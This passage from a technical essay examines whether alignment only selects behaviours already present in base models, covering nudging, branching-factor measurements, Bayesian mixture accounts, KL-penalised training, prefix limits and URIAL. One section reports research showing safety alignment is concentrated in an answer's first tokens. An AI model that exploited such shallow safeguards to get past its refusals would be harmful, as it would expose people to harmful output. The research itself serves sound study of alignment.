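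Yang and colleagues say they computed BF as in their earlier experiments, but they don't explain how they handled the inserted words in the average. For long answers, the earlier method relies on the surprise of tokens that the model drew from its own distribution, but an inserted word comes from a different model. If the base model gave that word a 1% probability, its surprise is 4.6 nats, whatever the entropy at that step. If nucleus sampling had removed the word from the base model's options, its probability would be zero and its surprise infinite. The calculation therefore needs a special rule for these words, and the choice of rule could change the size of the result.

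Measuring BF only after the opening would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the program inserts another word from the small model whenever the base model becomes uncertain again. In Fei and colleagues' tests on Just-Eval-Instruct, inserted tokens made up 15.7% of the text for Llama-2, 17.9% for OLMo and 5.5% for Gemma-2. At 15.7%, a 200-token answer would contain about 31 inserted tokens, far more than a single "Sure".

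In one extreme case, Fei and colleagues asked for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. OLMo-7b was uncertain at every token, so the small aligned model wrote the whole answer. A low BF for such an answer would describe only the small model.

Nudging also changes where answers stop. If nudged answers stop once the question is answered and unassisted ones run on into a new question, some of the difference in BF late in the text will come from comparing a nudged answer with the start of that new question.

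A cleaner version of the experiment would have the small model write only the first few words. The base model would then finish the answer alone, and the researchers would measure its entropy at every later step, including the uncertain ones. They could compare this with the entropy at the same positions after the base model's own opening, cutting both texts off where the answer to the original question ends. If BF were still lower after the aligned opening, the likely cause would be the base model's response to those words.

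### Comparisons that would isolate the assistant's style

Even this cleaner version would not show that the style of the opening was responsible. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, repeats the nudging experiment and argues that using a small model to nudge a large one isolates the effect of a stylistic prefix from the nudging model's own ability. This precaution is reasonable for some pairs of models but unconvincing for this one, because Fei and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves far more GSM8K problems without worked examples than the 70B base model does. The procedure also does not restrict the small model to stylistic words. If the base model is uncertain in the middle of a calculation, the small model can insert a number.

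The most useful control would replace Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3-8B, the base model of the same size, and change nothing else. The large model would still receive a word from a smaller model at each uncertain step, but the smaller model would not have been trained as an assistant. If BF fell just as far, most of the effect would come from the insertion rule. A larger fall with the aligned model would be much better evidence for Yang and colleagues' explanation.

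The claim about "Sure" needs a separate test, because this experiment inserts different words at different points and relies on the small model to choose them. A direct test would add only "Sure," at the start of every answer. The trouble with "Surely" suggests that the exact form matters, so the test should try "Sure", "Sure," and a longer phrase such as "Sure, here is".

The researchers would also need equally fluent openings that don't sound like an assistant. For a question about whether companies should make people change their passwords regularly, one answer could begin like an encyclopaedia entry ("Password expiry is a policy") and another like a forum post ("Honestly, at my company"). Both openings make the genre clear. If the encyclopaedic opening lowered BF as much as "Sure," did, the result would show that base models become more predictable once the genre is clear. That would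 still be compatible with the selection view, but assistant-style words would have no special role.

Openings should also match in length and in probability under the base model. Five words usually narrow down the coming text more than one word, and an opening that the base model would write in one of a thousand answers rules out far more of its usual output than an opening it would write in one of ten. One way to match them is to sample many openings from the base model and keep those with the same number of tokens and roughly the same total probability as the assistant's opening.

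Yang and colleagues measured BF with only one pair of models, but Fei and colleagues' task results show that pairs can differ widely. Nudging greatly improved Gemma-2's results but often left Llama 3 performing worse than its own small aligned model. A test across families, such as Llama-2-7b-chat nudging Gemma-2-27b, would show whether the effect on entropy depends on the two models having had similar training. Testing OLMo would also be useful because its small and large aligned models often favor different words. A large fall in BF there would suggest that the exact words matter less than the fact that they come from another model.

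Finally, the nudged model needs to be compared with Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the same prompts, because its BF may be lower than the base model's but still far above the aligned model's. If the nudged and aligned models had the same BF, that would support the claim that a few words can reproduce the aligned model's level of predictability, but not that they reproduce its choice of answers.

### Worked examples can bring the base model close without any inserted words

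In Yang and colleagues' test at a temperature of 0.6, the 70B base and aligned models had almost the same BF without help from a second model. The researchers gave every model five worked examples before each question from MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The table also includes the smaller pair of models and the accuracy at two temperatures with the same nucleus cut of p = 0.9.

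| Model | BF at T = 0.6 | Accuracy at T = 0.6 | Accuracy at T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1.31 | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 54.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 63.0% | 57.5% |

In the dissertation, Yang reports that resampling changes these BF values by only about 0.01, so the differences of 0.03 and 0.04 between base and aligned models are probably real. They are far smaller than the two- to fivefold gaps in the main experiments at T = 1.0. The large base model and the small aligned model have the same BF to two decimal places, although their accuracy differs by 15 points at T = 0.6.

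The worked examples probably explain much of why the two 70B models were similarly accurate, because they show the base model how to lay out its reasoning and where to put the answer. When Fei and colleagues tested the same two models on MMLU with no examples, the base model scored 57.9% and the aligned model 78.4%. The question sets are different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap was about 20 points without examples and only half a point with them.

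Temperature probably matters more for BF. The main MMLU experiments also put varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt, and at T = 1.0 the aligned models still had a much lower BF on average than the base models. So examples alone don't seem to remove the gap.

Combining a lower temperature with a nucleus cut can greatly reduce BF at a single step. Suppose a base model gives one token a probability of 60% and ten others 4% each. At T = 1.0, a cut at p = 0.9 keeps nine of the eleven tokens, and BF at that step is 3.9. At T = 0.6, the top token's probability rises to just over 90%, so the cut removes all the others and BF drops to 1. An aligned model that already gave the top token 95% would have a BF of 1 at both temperatures. The lower temperature would therefore close the gap between the two models without changing either one's most likely token.

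Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 also lowered the 70B base model's accuracy by 6 points and that of its aligned version by 1 point. The losses for the smaller pair were closer, at 7 and 5.5 points, so alignment doesn't always do much to reduce the loss from a higher temperature.

A column on the study's project page, *Investigating LLM Probability Concentration via Branching Factor (BF)*, complicates this account. The column, labelled "BF@1", lists 2.41 for Llama-3-70B and 2.44 for its aligned version, and 2.53 and 2.73 for the smaller base and aligned models. The page doesn't define the label. If it refers to the first token of the answer, then worked examples and a temperature of 0.6 together removed the aligned models' usual advantage where it tends to be largest. If it refers to a temperature of 1, the examples alone closed the gap, which would be hard to reconcile with the main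 MMLU results.

Running both models with zero and five examples, at both temperatures, would separate the two effects. Giving the base model no examples but starting its answer with "Sure," would show how much of the same fall in BF an assistant-style opening can produce by itself.

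## Why conditioning lowers entropy, and how selecting differs from reshaping

A short opening can make a base model's output much more predictable just by showing what kind of text the model is continuing, because some kinds are far easier to predict than others. The probability theory that explains this also gives a way to tell selection from reshaping.

### A base model as a mixture of kinds of text

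Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a language model's distribution as a weighted sum of components, for example one for each source of training text, whose weights change with the prompt:

P(y) = w₁ P₁(y) + w₂ P₂(y) + …

Here the weight w₁ is the probability that the text is of kind 1, and P₁(y) is the probability of y within that kind. By Bayes' rule, each kind's weight after an opening is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the opening within that kind.

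Suppose that a question has three possible kinds of continuation, with these invented numbers:

| Kind of text | Weight before | Entropy per token | Probability of starting with "Sure," | Weight after "Sure," |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's answer | 0.1 | 0.2 nats | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Forum thread | 0.6 | 2.0 nats | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| List of questions | 0.3 | 2.5 nats | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Multiplying each old weight by the probability of "Sure," gives 0.03, 0.003 and 0.0003. These add up to 0.0333, the probability that the base model writes "Sure," unprompted. Dividing each product by this total gives the new weights.

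The opening lowers the average entropy, weighted by the probability of each kind of text, from 1.97 to 0.38 nats per token, which cuts the effective number of options from 7.2 to 1.5. It does this only by making the most predictable of the three kinds much more likely. The network's parameters are unchanged, and none of the three kinds has become more predictable.

The base model would write this opening in only one of every 30 answers, so the opening's surprise is −log₂ 0.0333, or about 4.9 bits.

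The averages leave out the uncertainty about which kind of text is coming, which can raise the entropy of the next token by up to 0.90 nats before the opening and up to 0.35 nats after it. Even in the least favourable case, entropy would fall from 1.97 to 0.74 nats. Over a long answer, the correction per token is negligible because the kind of text has to be determined only once.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive this picture from how networks learn. Suppose training repeatedly picks a source at random, draws a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to predict that sequence better. The predictor with the lowest average error weights each source by its probability given the text so far. A flexible enough network approaches this predictor as training converges. A real language model has limited capacity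 and data, so it only approximates this predictor and may depart from the theory on unusual inputs. The formula also doesn't imply that the network stores each kind of text separately, since any distribution can be split into components in many ways.

### Openings that raise entropy

The same rule can make a model less predictable. Suppose the continuation begins with "2." instead, and this opening has a probability of 0.2 in lists of questions, 0.001 in forum threads and 0.0001 in assistant answers. The weight of the question list rises to 0.99, so the kind of text is almost certain, but the average entropy of the next word rises from 1.97 to 2.49 nats.

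Extra information lowers entropy only on average. If a model writes its own openings, knowing the opening can't raise the entropy of what comes next, averaged over those openings. But a particular opening can raise or lower it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that typical prompts tend to narrow the range of likely tasks, while atypical ones can widen it. They give the example of a coin that is almost certainly fair but has a small chance of always landing the same way up. If the chance that it always lands tails is 1%, seven tails in a row raise that chance to 56%, so an observer who was nearly sure the coin was fair becomes unsure.

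This may partly explain why BF tends to fall after a base model's own text but jumps after a block of random tokens. A "Sure," inserted by an experimenter lowers entropy only if the kinds of text in which it is common are also predictable.

### What a fixed opening leaves unchanged

Fixing an opening s removes every answer that begins differently and rescales the rest:

P(y | s) = P(y) / P(s) if y begins with s, and 0 otherwise

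The divisor is the same for every remaining answer, so their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose a base model gives "Sure, have tea" a probability of 1.8% and "Sure, have coffee" 1.2%, and no other answer begins with "Sure,". After the opening, their probabilities are 60% and 40%, which is the same 3 to 2 ratio as before.

The overall share of tea can still change a lot. If most forum posters prefer coffee, tea might make up only 30% of the base model's recommendations across all openings. Tea's share then doubles to 60% after "Sure,", even though the odds between the two "Sure," answers have not changed. An aligned model that recommends tea twice as often as its base model may therefore only be selecting a kind of text. A researcher has to compare the two models after the same opening to find out.

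### How reward training can change the odds

Preference training can change those odds directly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual form of RLHF, which rewards the model for good answers but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the starting model, p is the trained one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ p₀), is the average of log(p/p₀) over answers drawn from p. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best possible trained model is

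p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(p*/p₀) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the p₀ terms and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Only the second part depends on p, and it is at its best when p equals p*.

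For two answers a and b, the odds after training are

p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Unlike a fixed opening, then, training changes the odds between two answers whenever their rewards differ.

If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and r/β equals the logarithm of each probability, training would square each probability and rescale, giving 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after rounding. Rewards could follow this pattern if raters preferred the most familiar wording. The top answer would go from 2.5 to 6.25 times as likely as the bottom one, and entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.85 nats. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) reports a similar change during reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, with the top-ranked token becoming even more likely relative to the others.

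Raters might instead prefer the third answer. If the reward multiplies its probability by ten before rescaling, the three probabilities become 0.18, 0.11 and 0.71. Entropy is 0.79 nats, close to the previous case, but the least likely answer has become the most likely.

Reward training can leave the relative odds of acceptable answers unchanged. Korbak and colleagues discuss a filter that gives zero probability to any text containing a swear word and keeps all other texts in their original proportions. A reward that gives every good assistant-style reply the same value and everything else a lower one would also preserve the proportions among the good replies.

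For this kind of training, the selection view therefore amounts to the claim that acceptable replies get nearly equal rewards. Shifting the ratio of tea to coffee from 60:40 to 95:5 takes a reward difference of about 2.5β, while shifting it to 58:42 takes less than 0.1β. With a weak penalty, even a slight preference among raters can produce the larger shift.

Korbak and colleagues call the process Bayesian inference, with the original model p₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence. The reward can stand for evidence of any kind, so this description doesn't by itself support the selection view. For any target distribution p over answers that the original model could produce, the reward r = β log(p/p₀) makes p the optimum. Depending on the reward, the optimum can keep the original odds between two assistant-style answers, change them slightly or reverse them.

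It also describes an ideal end point that training may not reach. The network may be unable to represent the optimum exactly, and developers often stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Without a penalty or early stopping, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among those that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward.

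The starting model p₀ has also usually been through supervised fine-tuning, which has a different optimum. That optimum matches the distribution of the training answers and doesn't depend on the base model's probabilities. Those probabilities still affect the result because training is brief and uses few examples, so most of the model's behaviour on new prompts has to come from pre-training.

### Comparing the two models after the same opening

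The contrast between conditioning and reward training suggests a test, which is to give the base and aligned models the same question and opening and compare the probabilities they assign to every possible continuation. The two distributions should match if alignment has only selected a kind of text and the opening identifies that kind, but they should still differ if alignment has also changed the probabilities within it.

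The difference between the models splits exactly into these two parts. Let A be the aligned model and B the base model:

KL(A ‖ B) = KL between their openings + average KL between their continuations after the same opening

The second part averages over openings that the aligned model writes. Suppose the aligned model always begins with "Sure,", which the base model writes with probability 0.0333. The first part is then 4.9 bits, which is the opening's surprisal under the base model. If the base model then continues with tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, while the aligned model continues with tea 95% of the time and coffee 5%, the second part is only 0.48 bits.

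About 91% of the total difference is in the opening, but the aligned model has almost stopped recommending coffee. Two models can therefore differ mainly in their first few words and still give different advice. Whether they do depends on how large the difference after the opening is and which words it affects.

A very short opening could make the test unfair to the selection view. In the earlier example, the base model still has a 10% chance of writing something other than an assistant's answer after "Sure,", so its continuations would differ from the aligned model's even if alignment had only selected. Suppose the next words are "here is", which have a probability of 0.2 in assistant answers and 0.01 in the other two kinds of text. The chance that the text is not an assistant's answer then drops to about 0.5%. If the selection view is right, the gap between the models should shrink as the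 opening makes the kind of text clearer.

An opening can also contain too much of the answer. After "Sure, I'd recommend tea because", both models will write about tea, so comparing them can't show whether one would otherwise have recommended coffee. The best openings establish the kind of text without determining the answer, and are ones the aligned model often writes by itself.

The researchers should compare the full distributions at a temperature of 1, because nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 would turn a 95:5 split into 100:0 but leave a 60:40 split unchanged.

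### What a prefix can and can't elicit

Some aligned behaviour may be impossible to reproduce in the base model with any opening. Genewein and colleagues show that a suitable prompt, if it can be long enough, can make an ideal predictor perform any single task to which pre-training gave a nonzero weight. They say prompting may fail when a task requires behaviour unlike anything in the pre-training mixture, or when the target is itself a mixture of tasks.

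They tested the theory on small networks that had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. In one experiment, the target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the prefix was six tokens long. No sequence of six ordinary flips was enough for optimal predictions, because after k heads in n flips, an ideal predictor gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads. One head in six flips therefore gives 25%, and none gives 12.5%. A longer prefix could do better, since 19 heads in 98 flips gives exactly 20%.

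A soft prefix of the same length did succeed. Soft prefixes consist of vectors found by numerical optimisation. These vectors needn't correspond to any word in the vocabulary, and they can put the network into states that ordinary text can't.

In another experiment, the target was a coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be 20% or 80%. No prefix produced optimal predictions, even when the soft prefix was lengthened from 6 to 25 vectors, but changing the network's weights did. After a run of flips, an ideal predictor's distribution over the coin's bias has a single peak around the observed frequency, so no run can produce peaks at both 20% and 80%. A language model's prior is much messier, so the same limit may not apply. But the experiment shows that training can produce a distribution that conditioning can't, even when the pre-training data included both biases.

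Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reach a related conclusion from the structure of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An attention layer computes a weighted average over the tokens in the text, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. In the first such layer, a prefix can take some of the weight but can't change how the remaining weight divides among the other tokens. If three tokens have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and the prefix takes half, they end up with 30%, 15% and 5%. The prefix therefore only adds a fixed shift to the layer's output and scales down the rest, while fine-tuning can change how the weight divides among those tokens.

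They illustrated this with very small models that sorted lists of ten digits:

- A one-layer model that had learned to sort in ascending order reached 85% accuracy on descending order after full fine-tuning. With a learned prefix it scored 0%.
- Another model had seen four tasks equally often (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), with nothing to indicate which was wanted. It chose among them roughly at random. A learned prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.
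- A 40-layer model that knew the same four tasks could combine two of them. With a learned prefix, it sorted a list and added one to each element with 93% accuracy. It managed only 1% on a new kind of task, replacing each digit by the number of times it appears.

The second experiment is a clear case of selection. The model could already do all four tasks, and the prefix determined which one it did. The prefix reduced the model's uncertainty about the task from nearly log 4 (1.39 nats) to almost zero without changing its weights.

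The prefixes in these experiments were learned vectors in every layer. These can do everything that words can and more, so where they fail, ordinary prompts should fail too. But Petrov and colleagues worked mostly with toy problems, and they acknowledge that a prefix can alter attention in later layers. In large models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and more so as the prefix grew longer. The result for the first layer still holds, but it doesn't reliably predict what a deep network can do with a long prompt.

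Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove limits for prompts made of ordinary tokens. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers by switching between prompts of reasonable length. A prompt much shorter than the answers also has little influence on the later part of the output, so it is unlikely to make a model succeed at a long task it fails without the prompt. These theorems cover arbitrary tasks, whereas the tasks people care about are often well represented in pre-training. Still, the theorems suggest that when a word or two greatly improves a long answer, the base model must have supplied nearly all of the content.

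Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. If a researcher tries a hundred openings and none makes the base model match the aligned one, a better opening may still exist. Finding an opening that works is strong evidence that the behaviour was available, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence against it.

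### Counting the information needed to reach a behaviour

The selection view risks being trivially true. Before any truncation, a language model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. In that sense a base model already "contains" every possible behaviour, and alignment could not add one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum of KL-penalised training also gives every output some probability if the original model did. The proof sets no useful lower limit on those probabilities, so an output can become too rare for anyone to see.

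The mixture account has a similar weakness, because any change counts as selection if the kinds of text are defined narrowly enough. If alignment changes the ratio of tea to coffee from 60:40 to 95:5, a defender of selection could say that it selected a narrower kind of text, written by assistants who like tea.

One reply is to count the information needed to reach the behaviour. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 could produce any 200-token answer, but singling out a particular one takes 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits. Writing out the answer in full takes just as many, so the program contributes nothing. In the invented example, by contrast, 4.9 bits were enough to make an assistant's answer likely, and the same opening would work for many questions.

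Small departures from the base model's preferences can add up. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where reinforcement learning had substantially changed the distribution. Under one training method, only about 5% of the trained model's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, so most of the new choices were individually plausible. But if an answer requires ten tokens that each have a base probability of 10%, the base model would choose all ten only about once in ten billion attempts, a surprisal of about 33 bits.

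*The Invisible Leash* (2025) instead uses a practical cut-off, counting a solution as within a model's reach only if repeated sampling finds it. By that standard, problems that the base model had not solved made up at most 2% of the trained models' successes. This result depends on the number of samples, but it isn't true by definition.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that reinforcement learning succeeds if the base model takes the right step often enough. If it doesn't, training can reinforce a worse method that sometimes reaches the correct answer. Training can therefore fail to strengthen a behaviour that is too rare in the base model, even if its probability is above zero.

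Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their shortest-program measure to define the superficial alignment hypothesis. A task T consists of its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. With P standing for a program, the complexity of the task at an average score of δ is

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model with weights θ, whose size doesn't count. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a long program from scratch but only a short one with a pre-trained model. A random-token generator fails this test because access to it doesn't shorten any program. The researchers plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without setting a threshold for "short".

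Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built programs in three ways and kept the best. One kind contains a prompt, another contains training examples for fine-tuning the model, and the third contains a small set of additional weights. They measure the length of text by how unlikely it is under the model, since a compression program can store likely text in fewer bits. On this scale, "Sure," in the invented example takes up 4.9 bits.

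Among the shortest programs, those that used prompts scored best. Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to 72.2%. The script for running a prompt takes up 3,704 bits before any examples are added, so much of a program this small is ordinary code. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score only to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved it.

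Following instructions exactly required more. The models needed somewhat more than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests requirements that a program can check. This is tiny next to the terabytes of pre-training data, but far more than a short assistant-style opening could supply.

The researchers then compared checkpoints from before and after post-training. The pre-trained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes had little effect. Some of that reduction may be specific to these tests, because post-training included training data for both.

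Post-training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. This looks like more than easier access to existing abilities, but it doesn't prove that the pre-trained model lacked them. The measured program lengths are only upper bounds, and better programs may exist. A program that matches the post-trained scores must exist, because it could store the post-trained weights and ignore the original ones. That program would be gigabytes long, so the length of a program is more informative than whether one exists.

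Task complexity answers the triviality objection well, but it doesn't show whether alignment preserves the relative odds of different answers. The score depends on how good the answers are, so a model that recommends tea 60% of the time can score the same as one that recommends it 95% of the time. Testing the selection view in this framework would require a score that measures how closely the adapted base model matches the aligned model's whole distribution. Researchers could then ask how many bits an opening needs to achieve that match, and whether any opening of reasonable length can achieve it.

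## How closely a prompted base model reproduces an aligned one

Researchers have compared base and aligned models word by word and answer by answer. In most word-by-word comparisons, the base model is given the aligned model's answer up to some point and predicts the next token. It looks much closer to the aligned model in these comparisons than when it writes the whole answer itself.

### Where the aligned model's words rank in the base model

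Lin and colleagues had aligned models answer 1,000 requests by greedy decoding. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and the aligned model's token was in the base model's top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs, Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral-7B with its instruct version, gave similar results. The researchers put the share of shifted positions at 5% to 7% across the three pairs. (The Llama-2 figures imply 7.8%, slightly above that range.)

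The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Rem" (the start of a closing sentence that begins with "Remember"). In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length came at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model.

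These figures are a poor measure of entropy, because two models can have the same top token but give it very different probabilities. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 30% and seven others 10% each, while the aligned model gives the same token 99% and one other token 1%. The position counts as unshifted, but the branching factor is 7.2 for the base model and 1.06 for the aligned one. Two models could agree on the top token at every position and still differ tenfold in branching factor.

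The aligned model's text also establishes what the answer is about, so the base model doesn't have to. High agreement late in an answer therefore shows that the base model can continue an assistant's text, which is a weaker result than showing that it is likely to write that text on its own.

At a shift rate of 7.8%, a 200-token answer contains about 16 shifted tokens, which together make that exact answer very unlikely under the base model. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that few changes aren't necessarily simple changes. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% can still be very hard to find.

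*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the analysis for newer training methods, using reasoning and mathematics problems. It examined models after supervised fine-tuning and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. For one of these methods, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, which is close to the Llama-2 result. After supervised fine-tuning, the shifted tokens were mostly words such as "requested", "algorithm", "grid" and "output". Greetings and disclaimers seem to dominate the shifted tokens only when the training data favor them.

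*Sparse but Critical* avoids the problem with ranks by comparing the two models' whole distributions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for ones that don't overlap. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the text again came from the trained model. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with the DAPO method and more than 98% with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

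A training method can therefore leave most next-token distributions, and their entropy, almost unchanged. But many of these positions already had low entropy, so training could do little to sharpen them. Where DAPO did make large changes, it sometimes overrode the base model's high-confidence predictions.

The Qwen researchers then tested how much the changed tokens matter. They let the base model write, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. On the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2024, replacing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the SimpleRL model. Matching the stronger DAPO model's accuracy of over 44% took about 280 replaced tokens, or 7.8% of the answer. Replacing about 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's was enough to lower its accuracy to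 8%.

At the positions with large changes, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This fits the selection view quite well. But replacing tokens in this way resembles nudging with a better guide. It requires running the trained model at every step to determine where to intervene, and knowing where to intervene may be a large part of what training added.

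### Changes near the start of the answer

Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence between base and aligned models shrinks over an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked better than fifth on average in the base model, and late in the answer the base model gave it a probability close to 1. In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence was also highest at the start. It rose slightly again at the end, where a model formats its result and ends its answer. Individual answers also had peaks scattered throughout.

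The base and aligned models' predictions may differ less later in an answer because alignment mostly changes how answers begin, or because the base model has by then read enough of the aligned model's text to learn what to expect. Text from a third model helps to tell these explanations apart. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the divergence on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers that neither the base nor the aligned model had written. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was still much higher in the first few tokens than later. The early divergence therefore doesn't depend on the base model reading the aligned model's text, although any long shared text may draw two models' predictions together.

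The same study includes one of the more direct tests of what a short opening does to a base model. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues put openings of this kind into the base models' answers, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge the results. The harmful share of answers was:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
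|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening. The five-word opening "I apologize, but I cannot" brought both base models close to those scores on this measure. It had a much stronger effect than "I apologize" alone, as one would expect if an opening works by ruling out other kinds of text. Text that starts with the longer opening and then carries out the request would be rare in any corpus, so the base model had ample chance to learn the pattern in pre-training.

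The opening also commits the base model to refusing. After "I apologize, but I cannot", it would probably refuse even a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. An aligned model has to choose its opening based on whether the request is harmful, and the experiment gives no evidence that the base model can do this unaided. The researchers also didn't measure entropy, so the results don't show whether the refusals varied in wording or were nearly the same each time.

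The training method affects how far into an answer the changes reach. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged preference training. The concentration of changes in the first few tokens is therefore a feature of common methods, and results from Llama-2 may not carry over to models trained differently.

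### Prompting with three example answers

If most of the shifted tokens are stylistic, showing a base model the right style might be enough to make it respond like an aligned one. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), which uses the same 1,011-token prompt for every request. It starts with a system prompt, a general instruction describing a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant. Three example requests with answers follow, on renewable energy, interrogating a suspect, and taking revenge on a friend who stole money. Each answer is friendly, gives details (in a numbered list where suitable) and ends with a short summary.

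GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The base model Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a simple question-and-answer template and 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 4.47. With URIAL, the larger or stronger base models scored higher than their aligned versions (4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70b and 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7B).

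Plain-style examples raised Llama-2-7b's score only to 3.18, so style mattered, though URIAL also adds a system prompt. Part of the gap between plain examples and URIAL comes from safety, which rose from 1.97 with plain examples to 4.29 with URIAL. Helpfulness rose less, from 3.32 to 4.22.

In late 2023 these scores were strong evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Even then, the researchers wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues soon found a wider gap, as they report in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and a GPT-4 judge gives each answer up to ten points:

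| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, aligned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With URIAL, the two older base models, which were also in the original study, still score higher than their aligned versions on the first answer. The newer ones score at least a point lower than theirs. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the first-answer score with URIAL barely changed, while the aligned model's score rose by 1.6 points. The most likely reason is better post-training, since Llama 3's post-training also seems to have directly improved its mathematics and reasoning.

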